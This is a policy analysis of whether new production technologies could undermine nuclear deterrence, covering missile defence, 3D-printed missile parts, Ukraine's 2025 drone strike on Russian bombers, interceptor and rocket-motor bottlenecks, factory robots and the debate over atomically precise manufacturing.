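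Combat provides some evidence of how well missile defences work, but only against shorter-range missiles. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, after giving advance warning. About half failed on their own. The panel estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest, and about ten hit their targets. Israel suffered little damage because the warheads were conventional and the targets were mostly air bases. Ten nuclear warheads hitting cities would have been a catastrophe. Intercontinental warheads are also harder to intercept because they travel more than twice as fast as Iran's did.

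### Other ways to deliver a warhead

A rival that no longer trusted its ballistic missiles could use other delivery systems. Russia is developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Vladimir Putin has presented both as answers to American missile defence. He has also suggested that the Sarmat ballistic missile could fly over the South Pole, away from most American radars. An interceptor in orbit might still hit Sarmat as it climbed, but it could not stop a cruise missile flying low through the atmosphere.

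CBO's notional system includes 35 regional sites partly to defend against weapons other than ballistic missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* reports that the sites' interceptors could engage cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders as well as ballistic warheads. Cheaper production would make it easier to build more of these sites. None of the system's four layers is designed to stop an underwater drone or a bomb brought into a harbour by ship.

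## Today's production tools as observed

Today's printers, drones and robots are the closest we have to direct evidence of what the first versions of better tools would do. *Peril and Promise* (Bajema and DiEuliis, 2017) reports that in 2016 the missile maker Raytheon said it could print more than 80 per cent of a guided missile's components and hoped soon to print them all. Ten years later, in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and its allies fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in five weeks. At the build rate of 600 a year given in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), factories would need almost three years to replace them. Being able to print a missile's parts did not mean being able to produce missiles quickly.

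### Printed parts in missiles and warheads

Arms makers now print parts for weapons that are already in service. Insinna (2026), in *3D printing company Divergent to produce Tomahawk structure at new factory*, reports that Divergent will make part of the Tomahawk cruise missile's structure. Divergent's chief executive, Lukas Czinger, called this an additional supply for Raytheon, which makes the missile. More Tomahawks could matter to deterrence because Snyder's calculations suggest that a few could destroy a missile silo.

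Smaller firms are designing new missiles around 3D printing. The New York Sun's *How a Tiny California Company Is Using 3D Printing* describes a cruise missile from CoAspire, whose executive vice-president says the firm can change the design very quickly. X-Bow, a start-up, prints solid rocket motors and has built about 2,100 of them. Tom's Hardware's *US Army to use 3D-printed rocket motors for low-cost cruise missiles* reports that X-Bow has cut the time to make a prototype to days. These claims come from companies that sell the products, and they mostly concern how fast a design can change, not how many missiles a factory can deliver.

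3D printing often supports older methods instead of replacing them. *Printing with sand* (Judson, 2025) describes Rock Island Arsenal, a US Army factory that uses 3D printers alongside historic forges. Printing a sand mould saves workers the time of carving a pattern, but they still have to melt and pour the metal and finish the casting.

Some of the few published figures on savings from 3D printing come from the American nuclear weapons complex. Dura reports in *Accelerating the Implementation of Holistic Advanced Manufacturing* that the complex printed its first component for a stockpiled weapon in 2018. Its Kansas City plant saved more than $124 million by printing over 63,000 tools, fixtures and moulds, or about $2,000 on each. Across the complex, printers made about 90 per cent of prototype tools and fixtures but only about 10 per cent of all tools, fixtures and moulds.

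These figures date from around 2020, and printing has probably spread since then, but $124 million was well under 1 per cent of the government's $19.8 billion budget request for the complex for 2021. Printed fixtures help workers hold parts in place, but they do not fix the complex's ageing buildings or process its lithium. More than half of its facilities were over 40 years old, and it processed lithium in a building from 1943. The backlog of repairs came to $3.7 billion.

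How much printing changes a weapon's price depends on how much of that price comes from printable parts. If printed parts accounted for a fifth of a missile's cost and became ten times cheaper, the whole missile would cost 18 per cent less. American Machinist's *Lockheed Tripling Patriot Missile Output* puts the latest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, at about $7 million, which an 18 per cent saving would reduce to about $5.7 million. Raytheon's 80 per cent was a share of components, which may be very different from a share of cost.

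### Printing and the spread of nuclear weapons

Much of the writing on 3D printing and nuclear weapons concerns countries that do not yet have the weapons. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that printing could help such countries build a bomb. A digital file can carry some of the skill of the engineers who wrote it, and is easier to move across borders than a machine. A printing workshop also reveals less about what it makes than a factory with specialised tools does.

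Volpe later argued that the effect on rivals might matter as much as the effect on the bomb-maker. If printing made a civil nuclear programme look the same as a military one, neighbours might assume the worst and begin weapons programmes of their own, or attack first. But he also thought printing could reassure them, because printers keep digital records. A country that shared these with inspectors could show that it was making only reactor parts.

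The Stimson Center, an American think tank, sees both possibilities too. Civil operators have good reasons to print parts they can no longer buy. In 2017, for example, a Slovenian reactor received a printed pump part made without the original drawings. Existing export controls apply to printing mainly where it overlaps with other controlled technologies, which leaves gaps. The Stimson Center also expects production records to help inspectors trace parts and check that they are genuine.

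Sceptics reply that machining was never the main obstacle to a bomb. A country needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a printer does not supply. It also needs people with experience of designing, assembling and testing complicated devices. States have built bombs with ordinary workshops before. Computer-controlled machine tools, an earlier advance in precise production, had little visible effect on relations between states. Bajema and DiEuliis took the warning seriously but wrote in 2017 that the effect remained "mostly in the theoretical realm".

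More nuclear-armed states would not by themselves endanger an existing secure second-strike capability. But a new arsenal would be small at first and perhaps easy to locate, so both its owner and its rivals might have reasons to strike early. States with large plutonium stocks stand to gain more directly. They already have the material and expertise, so faster production of missiles and other parts could let them expand their arsenals sooner, which is a problem for arms race stability more than for non-proliferation.

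### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bomber bases in Russia with small drones it had smuggled into the country. It hid them in wooden cabins on lorries, had the lorries driven close to the bases and opened the roofs by remote control. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. By Ukraine's account, the operation used 117 drones and took about a year and a half to prepare.

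Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of the bombers that carry Russia's cruise missiles. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit and about ten destroyed. Ukraine's figures imply a fleet of roughly 120, so ten would be about 8 per cent. The Stimson Center calls the attack a strategic blow to Russia's cruise missile fleet. That description is fair because Russia no longer builds the fleet's older aircraft, but most of the bombers survived, as did all the silos, mobile launchers and submarines.

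Parked bombers are unusually easy targets, because a small explosion beside a fuel tank can burn the whole aircraft. A small drone could not carry enough explosive to break through a silo's heavy cover, and it could not find or reach a submarine on patrol. A submarine in port is more exposed, but its thick steel hull is far tougher than an aircraft's skin.

The attack defeated the bombers' usual defence of taking off in time, because drones launched from a nearby lorry do not produce the flare that early-warning satellites detect. Mobile missile launchers standing in the open at their garrisons might be vulnerable in the same way. Most launchers are in garrison in peacetime, so this possible vulnerability matters more than the loss of ten bombers.

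An attacker would find it hard to repeat such an attack on a much larger scale, though. Suppose each lorry has a 2 per cent chance of discovery before the attack. Five lorries would all escape notice about 90 per cent of the time, but 200 would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. One discovery could alert the defender's whole force. The defender can also build shelters, hang nets and search vehicles near its bases, none of which requires advanced technology.

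The attack's result depended mostly on Ukraine having a way to bring the drones within range and time to prepare in secret. Cheap production contributed little. Ukraine, which made few small drones before 2022, says it built about two million in 2024, largely from Chinese commercial parts, but the attack used only 117.

### Missiles and interceptors by the thousand

Military factories are expanding, but far more slowly than drone workshops did. In January, Lockheed Martin (2026) reached a seven-year agreement to raise its annual capacity for PAC-3 MSE interceptors from about 600 to 2,000. *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin announce plans to triple PAC-3 production* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive hopes to reach that capacity by the end of 2030. Lockheed Martin delivered 620 interceptors in 2025, over 20 per cent more than the year before, according to American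 Machinist. Growing from 620 to 2,000 in five years implies a doubling time of about three years.

Other programmes have similar targets. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to triple Patriot production and quadruple THAAD production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*). THAAD intercepts shorter-range missiles at higher altitudes. AlixPartners' *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers* describes a bigger build-up than that of the 1980s, with production of almost every priority weapon expanding at once and over $74 billion for munitions in the current budget request.

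Orders have risen faster than capacity. The Pentagon wants to buy 3,203 PAC-3 MSE missiles in the 2027 financial year, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s 800% PAC-3 MSE surge faces production bottleneck as Patriot demand soars*. That is more than five times as many as Lockheed delivered in 2025, and foreign buyers want them too. In *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judges the 2027 budget necessary but insufficient. Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, describes a "window of vulnerability" that will last until stocks recover.

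A factory can build missiles only as fast as its scarcest part arrives. If suppliers can deliver 6,000 motor cases a year but only 600 seekers, the devices that guide an interceptor to its target, the factory can finish 600 missiles a year. The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, therefore made a separate agreement with Boeing to triple production of PAC-3 seekers.

The scarcest part of a missile is often the solid rocket motor, a case packed with a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidiser, with an igniter and a nozzle to direct the exhaust. Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026) cites the software firm Govini's finding that the number of American motor makers fell from six to two between 1995 and 2017. Several start-ups have entered the market since, but many need the same suppliers. Chris Kubasik, who runs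 the motor maker L3Harris, said a third or fourth company would have to join the back of the queue.

| Input | Present limit | What better tools could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motor cases | Few makers of steel cases | Printed or wound composite cases, and better tooling |
| Nozzles | Seven to ten months' wait for some types | Better tooling, and more suppliers |
| Propellant ingredients | One American source of the main oxidiser | Automated chemical plants |
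| Other energetic parts | Up to a year's wait | Safer, more automated mixing |
| New suppliers | 18 to 24 months for a second maker of one binder | Faster design and inspection, but testing remains |
| Seekers | Output must rise with that of the missiles | Larger electronics lines |

Problems with a part's shape are usually easier to fix than problems with its chemistry. After L3Harris paid for new tooling at one maker of motor cases, monthly output rose elevenfold. A similar investment helped a nozzle supplier raise its capacity four and a half times. The Pentagon has also awarded $25 million for prototype production of printed motor cases. The two suppliers' gains are much larger than the planned growth in finished missiles, which shows that a large improvement in one part may do little to raise total output.

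Suppliers also have to qualify their products by proving that they work reliably under the conditions a missile will face. Andy Davis of Nammo, a Norwegian motor maker, said that a propellant has 10 to 12 finely balanced ingredients. If the supplier of an aluminium powder closes, Nammo may have to redevelop the propellant, then requalify it, the motor and perhaps the whole missile. Northrop Grumman, another motor maker, has a programme to test new methods and suppliers. It says that a new design now reaches qualification tests in 12 to 18 months, which could once take three years, according to ISS Tracker's *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*.

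Qualification would especially slow the adoption of an early-generation tool. A new way of making a part may change its strength or how it fails, even if its shape is identical. The first factories to use such a tool would have to test its products before anyone relied on them in a first strike, and an attacker needs more reliability than most customers do. Software could reduce the number of tests by predicting their results, but only after engineers had learned how far to trust the predictions.

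One component can delay a whole weapon. Motor problems, for example, set the Next Generation Interceptor back by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026) in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

In October 2025, an explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee killed 16 people. It began where workers mixed and heated explosives, and investigators estimated that at least 24,000 pounds detonated. The plant supplied several motor makers, so the accident affected them too. More automation could keep people away from such work, but plants would still need to separate buildings and limit how much explosive each one holds.

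A shortage of specialised workers or inspection equipment could also slow production of several weapons at once, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies study summarised in ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. The Center also warns that the industry is not set up for a long war that uses up missiles quickly. Rumbaugh and Karako, in *Solid Rocket Motors for Missile Defense*, disclose that Raytheon, Ursa Major and X-Bow paid for the work. All three companies would gain from higher spending on missiles or motors, though Govini and executives at several other companies describe the same bottlenecks.

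### Why present rates may mislead

American missile production has grown slowly partly because of how the government buys missiles. Companies do not build spare factories for orders that may never come. Helicon, a small firm in Florida, hoped to become the second supplier of a propellant binder, but budget disputes held up a promised $15 million contract, a problem that printers and robots would not have solved. The National Defense University's *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base* compares how well production of four munitions surged and attributes the differences to purchases and investments made before the crisis.

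A government preparing for a first strike might pay for capacity years in advance, so its factories could grow faster than America's have. Designers can also avoid scarce parts. *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts* (Stone, 2026) describes firms that build weapons with car chips and pipe made for gas drilling. These industries already produce in huge volumes, so using their parts may yield cheap missiles sooner than a new kind of production machine would.

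Even a determined buyer would need chemicals and time for tests. *Slow Burn* (Hoffmann, 2026) similarly argues that whether the newest motor companies widen the supply depends on how soon their motors qualify and where they get their materials. The American figures therefore indicate fairly well which inputs are hard to expand, but they are a poor guide to how fast expansion could be.

### Factory robots

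Most factory robots repeat a fixed movement very reliably. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted more than four million at work in 2024. They weld car bodies and move heavy parts well, as long as every part arrives in the expected place. To switch to a new missile without engineers rebuilding the line, a factory would need robots that can adapt to change.

One of the longer trials of a more flexible robot took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure, an American company, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there in about 1,250 hours of running time, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. Its target was to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly in each shift. The robots did real production work, but only on one task that engineers had prepared for months, and the results come from the robots'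 maker.

A success rate of 99 per cent, though good for a single task, is poor for a long sequence. If a product takes 100 steps and each succeeds independently 99 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of products will have no errors. At 99.9 per cent per step, about 90 per cent will have none. A lower success rate is tolerable for loading sheet metal because a robot that notices its mistakes can often try again, but a worker or machine mixing explosives may not get a second attempt.

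Robots also do not yet produce everything needed to make more robots. An industrial system that doubled its own capacity would have to make motors, gears, chips and sensors, assemble them, and build and power the new factory. The BMW trial covered one short step in a chain with thousands of human workers and outside suppliers. If robots took over half the work and the other half still proceeded at human speed, production could at most double. To double capacity very quickly, machines would have to speed up nearly all the steps, including mining, construction and repair.

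### Building with single atoms

In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. They dragged each atom across a nickel surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle so sharp that it can detect individual atoms. The job took about 22 hours, or one atom every 38 minutes. They had to work at a few degrees above absolute zero because the atoms would have drifted away at room temperature.

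Researchers have since become faster and more ambitious. In 2016 a team at Delft University of Technology stored a kilobyte of data by moving chlorine atoms on a copper surface, using about 8,000 positions to represent the bits. The chlorine pattern survived at around −196 °C, a far higher temperature than in Eigler and Schweizer's experiment. In both experiments, however, the researchers rearranged atoms on a flat surface and did not build a solid object.

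Atomically precise manufacturing would also have to make strong chemical bonds in chosen places. A Japanese group did this on a very small scale in 2003, using a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back. Australian physicists have made transistors and small quantum circuits by a related method. They use the tip only to strip hydrogen atoms from chosen places on silicon, then let phosphorus atoms settle in the gaps and bond there through ordinary chemistry.

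Chemists have produced larger quantities. In 2013 a British team led by David Leigh made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. About a billion billion of these machines worked at once and produced a few milligrams of material. Each took many hours to make its short chain, while the ribosomes in living cells add several amino acids a second. Other laboratories fold strands of DNA into designed shapes about 100 nanometres across, making billions of copies in a test tube. The shapes are useful for research, but they are soft and their parts are not fixed in place to within an atom's width.

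Laboratories have placed atoms precisely, a few at a time, and have mass-produced a narrow range of molecules. No one has combined the two in a machine that builds strong, varied products. Atom-by-atom placement is also far from production scale. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A tip that placed one atom every second, more than 2,000 times as fast as Eigler and Schweizer did, would take about 1.6 million billion years to build that gram. A million such tips would take 1.6 billion years.

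Faster tips alone could not close that gap. Even at a million atoms per second per tip, a factory would need nearly 600 billion tips to build a gram in a day. Advocates of APM expect to reach such numbers by having machines make more machines. The laboratory results do not rule this out, since cells multiply in much the same way. But none of these devices has copied itself, so there is no measured doubling time.

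### How far this helps a first strike

To strike first and be confident of escaping unacceptable damage, an attacker must find nearly all of the defender's weapons. Today's 3D printers, robots and atomic-scale tools have done almost nothing to make that easier. Small drones can carry cameras, but they cannot search a continent or the deep ocean. Cheap satellites have helped more, but mainly because of better electronics, series production and lower launch prices.

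Drones have changed two other conditions, but only for aircraft parked in the open. They can destroy these aircraft without setting off the usual missile warnings. A state that relied on a few unprotected bombers would have good reason to worry about both changes. Printing may soon add to the supply of conventional missiles that could attack silos, although these would still take hours to arrive from a distance. A state with submarines at sea would lose some weapons to such attacks but could still retaliate.

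Stopping the surviving missiles would require much more production capacity than anyone has now. Interceptors in low orbit last about five years, so a factory can keep at most five times its annual output in orbit. If a company could make orbiting interceptors as quickly as Lockheed made PAC-3 MSEs in 2025, it could keep about 3,100 in orbit. CBO's design needs 7,800 to engage 10 missiles at once. Engaging 30 would take 23,400, of which 4,680 would have to be replaced each year.

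With a doubling time of three years, a factory that started at 620 a year would take almost nine years to reach 4,680. In that time, a rival could build more missiles or switch to ones that burn out faster. If output doubled every year, the factory would reach the same rate in about three years, leaving the rival much less time to respond. No missile production today is growing nearly that fast, although Ukraine's drone workshops have exceeded that pace with simple products.

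## Atomically precise manufacturing and the argument over its first generations

At its planned rate of growth, Lockheed Martin will double its output of Patriot interceptors about every three years. Advocates of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) have imagined doubling times of days, hours or even minutes. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described what he called assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything, including more assemblers. He argued that the first state to have them could rapidly build a decisive military force. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) quotes his 1992 estimate that a production system could double itself in less than 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes.

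No one has built an atomically precise manufacturing system, so the argument is about designs on paper. Some of those who took the designs most seriously still thought nuclear deterrence could survive the first working machines, though one of them expected it to fail eventually.

### The case for alarm

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, set out the case in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). They describe a "nanofactory", a computer-controlled machine weighing a kilogram or more that takes in simple molecules and produces its own weight in finished goods within hours. Those goods could include another nanofactory. The factory could switch products without retooling, and a prototype would cost no more to make than a unit from a full production run. One weapon they imagine is a pilotless aircraft carrying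 thousands of much smaller aircraft, which would scatter and look for targets.

Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, argued that an arms race with nanofactories would be less stable than the nuclear one. Building nuclear weapons takes large laboratories and industrial plants, which other states can watch. With a nanofactory, a state could test a new weapon cheaply and then make vast numbers of it overnight, so no government would know how strong its neighbour might soon become. More states might own the technology than own nuclear weapons today, and the uncertainty could tempt some to strike before a rival armed. Treder also expected countries to trade less once they could make their own goods, which would remove another reason to keep the peace.

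Most of these reasons concern wars fought with the new weapons and do not explain how an attacker would escape nuclear retaliation, since its rival's submarines would still be at sea. Phoenix came closer to addressing this problem in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). He said that attacks and defences might become so varied, and change so quickly, that governments could no longer rely on a calculation like the one behind mutual assured destruction. Deterrence would then weaken because nobody could work out what would survive. Treder conceded, however, that such doubt might make governments more cautious.

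In 1995 Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Petersen and Egan repeated the remark in *Small Security* (2002), a paper for the US National Defense University. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (2014) that the promised new class of weapons "remains to be realized".

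### How a head start grows

*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022), an essay written for the effective altruism movement, gives a more modest definition than Drexler's. Ben Snodin, who has a doctorate in a related field, defines "consequential APM" as a system that makes a wide range of complex, high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product in three days or less.

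If the machinery is used to make more machinery, capacity doubles every three days. One kilogram becomes two by day 3, about a tonne by day 30 and about 1,000 tonnes by day 60, after 20 doublings. At Snodin's maximum price, those 1,000 tonnes would cost roughly $1 billion.

The machines would also need power. Phoenix and Treder cite a calculation of about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for a primitive nanofactory. At that rate, 1,000 tonnes of machinery making its own weight every three days would draw about 2.9 gigawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors supply. After eight more doublings, on day 84, it would need more electricity than the United States uses. Phoenix and Treder expect nanofactories to build their own solar collectors. They think a factory and everything that supports it might double in as little as a few days, but they call this speculation because nobody has a detailed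 design.

Fast doubling matters to deterrence because it magnifies a head start. If two states have the same doubling time T and one starts a time L after the other, the leader has 2^(L/T) times the follower's capacity.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage after a one-week head start | After a 30-day head start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years (planned for Patriot interceptors) | less than 1% | 2% |
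| One year | 1% | 6% |
| 30 days | 18% | 2 times |
| Three days (Snodin's definition) | 5 times | about 1,000 times |
| One day | 128 times | about a billion times |

The last row matches Phoenix's remark to GiveWell that a factory able to copy itself in a day could produce a billion factories in a month.

These ratios last only as long as both states can keep doubling. Suppose each runs out of power or materials at 1,000 tonnes. With a three-day doubling time and a one-week head start, the leader reaches that limit on day 60 and the follower catches up on day 67. The leader must use its advantage before then or slow the follower down, and a week is very little time to deploy and test the parts of a disarming strike.

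The formula also assumes that both states have equally good machines, which is unlikely in the early years. Being first with a slow machine may bring little advantage. If the leader's first machines double every 30 days, and a follower starts 60 days later with machines that double every 20 days, the follower catches up on day 180 and then pulls ahead.

### Why the first machines might fall short

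In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, presented *Nanotechnology and International Security* at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud (1997) argued that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the new systems had reached "a very refined state of development". He expected early systems to be slow, to use a lot of energy, and to need specially prepared materials and special surroundings, such as vats of fluid.

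An early machine could be very slow. Phoenix described to GiveWell a stage, perhaps lasting five to ten years, in which molecular tools could place billions of molecules a second. If each molecule weighed as much as 100 hydrogen atoms, a tool placing one billion a second would take about 190,000 years to build a gram. It would be a remarkable laboratory instrument, but it would not give its owner a new way to find submarines or stop missiles.

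Machines just short of Snodin's definition would be far more capable than the first tools, so the claim that early tools are too slow gets weaker as they improve. Their dependence on special plants would last longer than their slowness. A rival could identify and threaten such a plant, which would make a sudden build-up riskier for the plant's owner but would also give the rival a target in a crisis.

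Gubrud also expected radiation to damage the new machines, especially the early ones. Radiation breaks chemical bonds, and a device that depends on every atom may stop working after losing a few. He thought designers could make tougher versions, but that these would perform substantially worse. This sensitivity would matter most after the first nuclear explosion, when radiation could disable interceptors or the factories an attacker needed to recover. It would not stop sensors and sabotage devices from working before anyone fired.

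Gubrud's remaining reason was that he doubted politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, even with very refined machines. He thought leaders of a democracy would be unwilling to start an unprovoked war even against a large country that had already lost its nuclear weapons. This is a guess about character, and it gives little reason to expect the same restraint from dictatorships or from a government that expects to be attacked. Gubrud's own account of the 1950s suggests otherwise, since he describes American forces as ready to strike first whenever a major war looked inevitable, even after the Soviet Union had a credible deterrent.

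In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sketched a similar path, in which machines make a growing share of their own parts. One might make 50 per cent, a later one 90 per cent, and a still later one 99 per cent, with an expensive computer chip still missing. This complicates the scenario he began with, in which 100 groups race to build a machine that copies itself, and a group that succeeds a week before the others seems able to take over the world just by letting its machines double in number.

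Even if only 1 per cent of a machine's mass comes from an outside supplier, that supply can limit how fast more machines are built. Suppose a one-kilogram machine needs ten grams of chips, and the supplier delivers one kilogram of chips a day. The owner can then finish only 100 machines a day, however fast the existing ones work. Building 1,000 tonnes of machinery would take about 27 years instead of 60 days. A government could shorten this by stockpiling chips, of which it would need only ten tonnes, but it would have to know years ahead which chips the finished machine required.

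In Yudkowsky's story, the leading countries therefore advance in small steps, and no country ever gains a sudden military advantage. By the time one has machines that copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, others have machines that copy themselves from prepared materials, and the rest can build some on assembly lines. All the countries keep their old missiles, which deter "crude nanotechnology".

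He added that whoever had the factory would still have to design weapons and get them to work, and that a week's lead would probably be too short for that. Yudkowsky thought Drexler had been properly cautious everywhere except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part always fails visibly, at once and without side effects. Phoenix and Treder, who were far more alarmed, agreed that software would take most of the effort in developing smart weapons. They wrote that it is easy to paste a motor into a digital design but much harder to control that motor in a working robot.

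This is the most persuasive reason for doubting early tools, because the attacker has more work to do than the defender. The attacker needs a new system that can find weapons, destroy them and stop any that survive, and it must work the first time it is used in a real attack, while the defender can deter with missiles it tested decades ago. An attacker could narrow the gap by finishing its designs before the factory existed, which Phoenix called a "design-ahead" approach, but it could not test many of them. The factory's first products might also help. Snodin guessed that advanced nanotechnology would produce cheaper and more powerful computers before it changed weapons, and that these could speed up the development of AI. Software that could design and debug weapons would remove much of the delay.

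Yudkowsky did not endorse his reassuring story. He put a question mark after its happy ending and warned that it depended on many details, any of which could be wrong. He was willing to believe the ascent would be gradual, mainly because design is hard, but he also described later technologies that could make even a one-day lead decisive.

### What mature systems might do

Gubrud thought nuclear deterrence would not survive once the machines were mature. He expected that a country with a large enough lead could disarm even the United States of 1997 without retaliation, by combining several methods that would each be inadequate alone.

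A state with assemblers could begin by sheltering its people. Machines built by the assemblers would dig deep tunnels across the country, and new transport would empty the cities within hours. Gubrud thought a state might build all this in days during a crisis. But the digging would be hard to miss, because shelters for 300 million people, at ten cubic metres each, would require removing about eight billion tonnes of rock. Even if the shelters worked, the survivors would return to ruined cities.

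With atomically precise manufacturing, a state could build almost any number of interceptors. On the earlier figures, engaging 30 missiles at once would take 23,400 satellites at 715 kilograms each, or about 16,700 tonnes. A state that started with one kilogram of Snodin's machinery could have enough machines to build them all by day 75. The difficulty of building so many interceptors would no longer protect its rival's deterrent, but the state would still have to launch them and tell warheads from decoys.

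Gubrud also argued that once a build-up had filled the oceans with tiny sensors, nothing as large as a Trident submarine could stay hidden there. A mature industry could probably make enough sensors, since the millions needed to watch every patrol area would weigh only a few thousand tonnes at a kilogram each. Making each one able to detect a submarine five kilometres away would be harder, however cheap the sensors were.

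Gubrud's most troubling suggestion was covert sabotage. Devices as small as insects could enter a country secretly in peacetime, then swarm over its weapons at a set time or quietly disable them. Submarines have to return to port, where such devices could board them, so an attacker might not need to search the ocean. But each extra device would raise the risk of discovery, as with the drones Ukraine hid in lorries. Discovery might give the defender time to act, but Gubrud feared it might be the last warning before the attack.

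Two countries with equally mature technology would not be safe either. Their forces would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and a side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other's force before it responded. Petersen and Egan's defence paper quoted his conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" between rivals armed in this way. He did not claim to know that leaders would strike first. He wrote that huge nuclear arsenals ought to discourage any military adventure, but he was unsure that anyone could stay calm in such a confrontation.

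### Answering new machines with more warheads

The main objection to Gubrud's scenarios of a one-sided victory, which he raised himself, is that they assume the other country does not respond. A threatened state could build more nuclear weapons, hide them better and design missiles to get through the new defences. He estimated that China or India could reach tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with ordinary technology, and that the United States could reach hundreds of thousands. He found it easy to imagine millions of warheads with advanced nanotechnology.

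The survivor formula helps to explain such enormous numbers. If an attacker can locate 90 per cent of a force, a defender with 300 weapons still has 30 hidden. If the attacker can locate 99.9 per cent, the defender needs 30,000 weapons to keep 30 hidden, and at 99.999 per cent it needs three million. A defender could therefore offset much better sensors, but it would have to multiply its arsenal each time they improved. It would probably do better to protect a few weapons very well, if any method of hiding still worked.

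Aird and Aldred (2023), in *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons*, also think APM could let states build thousands or even millions of nuclear weapons cheaply and quickly. They warn that a war with such arsenals would be much more likely to threaten humanity's survival. They also quote a calculation by Carl Shulman that does not assume APM. If the United States and China spent the same share of their economies on the military as in the 1950s, and half of it on nuclear weapons, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. With several warheads per missile, they could have millions of warheads within about a decade.

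Neither country is doing this, which suggests that cost is not what limits the largest arsenals. Aird and Aldred draw the same inference but treat it as weak evidence, because North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps India may already be building about as fast as they can afford. Cheaper production would probably change those arsenals most. The great powers might also build far more if they believed their present forces would soon stop working.

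Obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium would slow down anyone trying to build nuclear weapons with a nanofactory. A nanofactory rearranges atoms and cannot turn one element into another, so it could make a missile's body from carbon but could not make plutonium from other elements. It could help indirectly by making equipment, and Open Philanthropy guesses that centrifuges for enriching uranium would be among the more worrying products. Someone would still have to mine the uranium and run it through the centrifuges.

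The shortage of plutonium could favour the attacker for a while. The attacker's sensors and interceptors need none, so their numbers could double every few days while the defender's stock of warheads barely grew. The defender's best immediate response would be to use the same manufacturing tools to build decoys and better hiding places, which also need no plutonium.

Snodin finds it plausible that advanced nanotechnology would produce weapons more useful to governments than nuclear weapons and less dangerous to humanity. Some states might prefer to replace their nuclear weapons with these. A state that did so would no longer rely on nuclear deterrence, and its safety would depend on whether the new weapons could also survive a surprise attack.

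### If the early period is short

Gubrud's and Yudkowsky's reasons all concern a period when the new machines work badly. Even if they are right about that period, it might last only weeks. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, call the time needed to reach exponential production a major variable in judging the danger.

The very short theoretical doubling times do not settle this, because they measure how fast a machine can be copied, not how fast it can be improved. Gubrud imagined mature machines that copy themselves in 15 minutes, so a rival that started an hour late would be 16 times weaker. But improving a poor machine takes new designs, materials and tests, however many copies of it exist. Phoenix listed some of the advances needed between the first crude tools and exponential production: nanoscale computers, assembly lines in place of single robot arms, and materials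 that are both strong and conductive. He thought the materials could cause especially long delays.

On the other side of the argument, a factory that could build any prototype within hours would shorten each round of testing, and better tools would help to build the next generation. Development could therefore speed up as the machines matured, when the stakes would be highest. A rival that needed five years to build decoys and new submarines would be safe if development took ten years, but not if it took one.

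### If one state works in secret

Phoenix told GiveWell that a government might secretly develop APM in as little as ten years, without warning. He said it could hire less prominent physicists and chemists to avoid the sign some people expect, which is that leading ones would stop publishing. Snodin thinks such a project is unlikely and that well-informed people would probably notice it. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about how plausible a secret project was, but thought that without one, a close observer of the field would be extremely unlikely to be taken by surprise.

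Keeping an early machine secret does not make it better at finding submarines, so a country's existing weapons would deter an attacker with crude tools whether or not the country knew about the tools. But secrecy would leave the country less time to prepare for the mature versions, because it needs warning to disperse its forces and build decoys.

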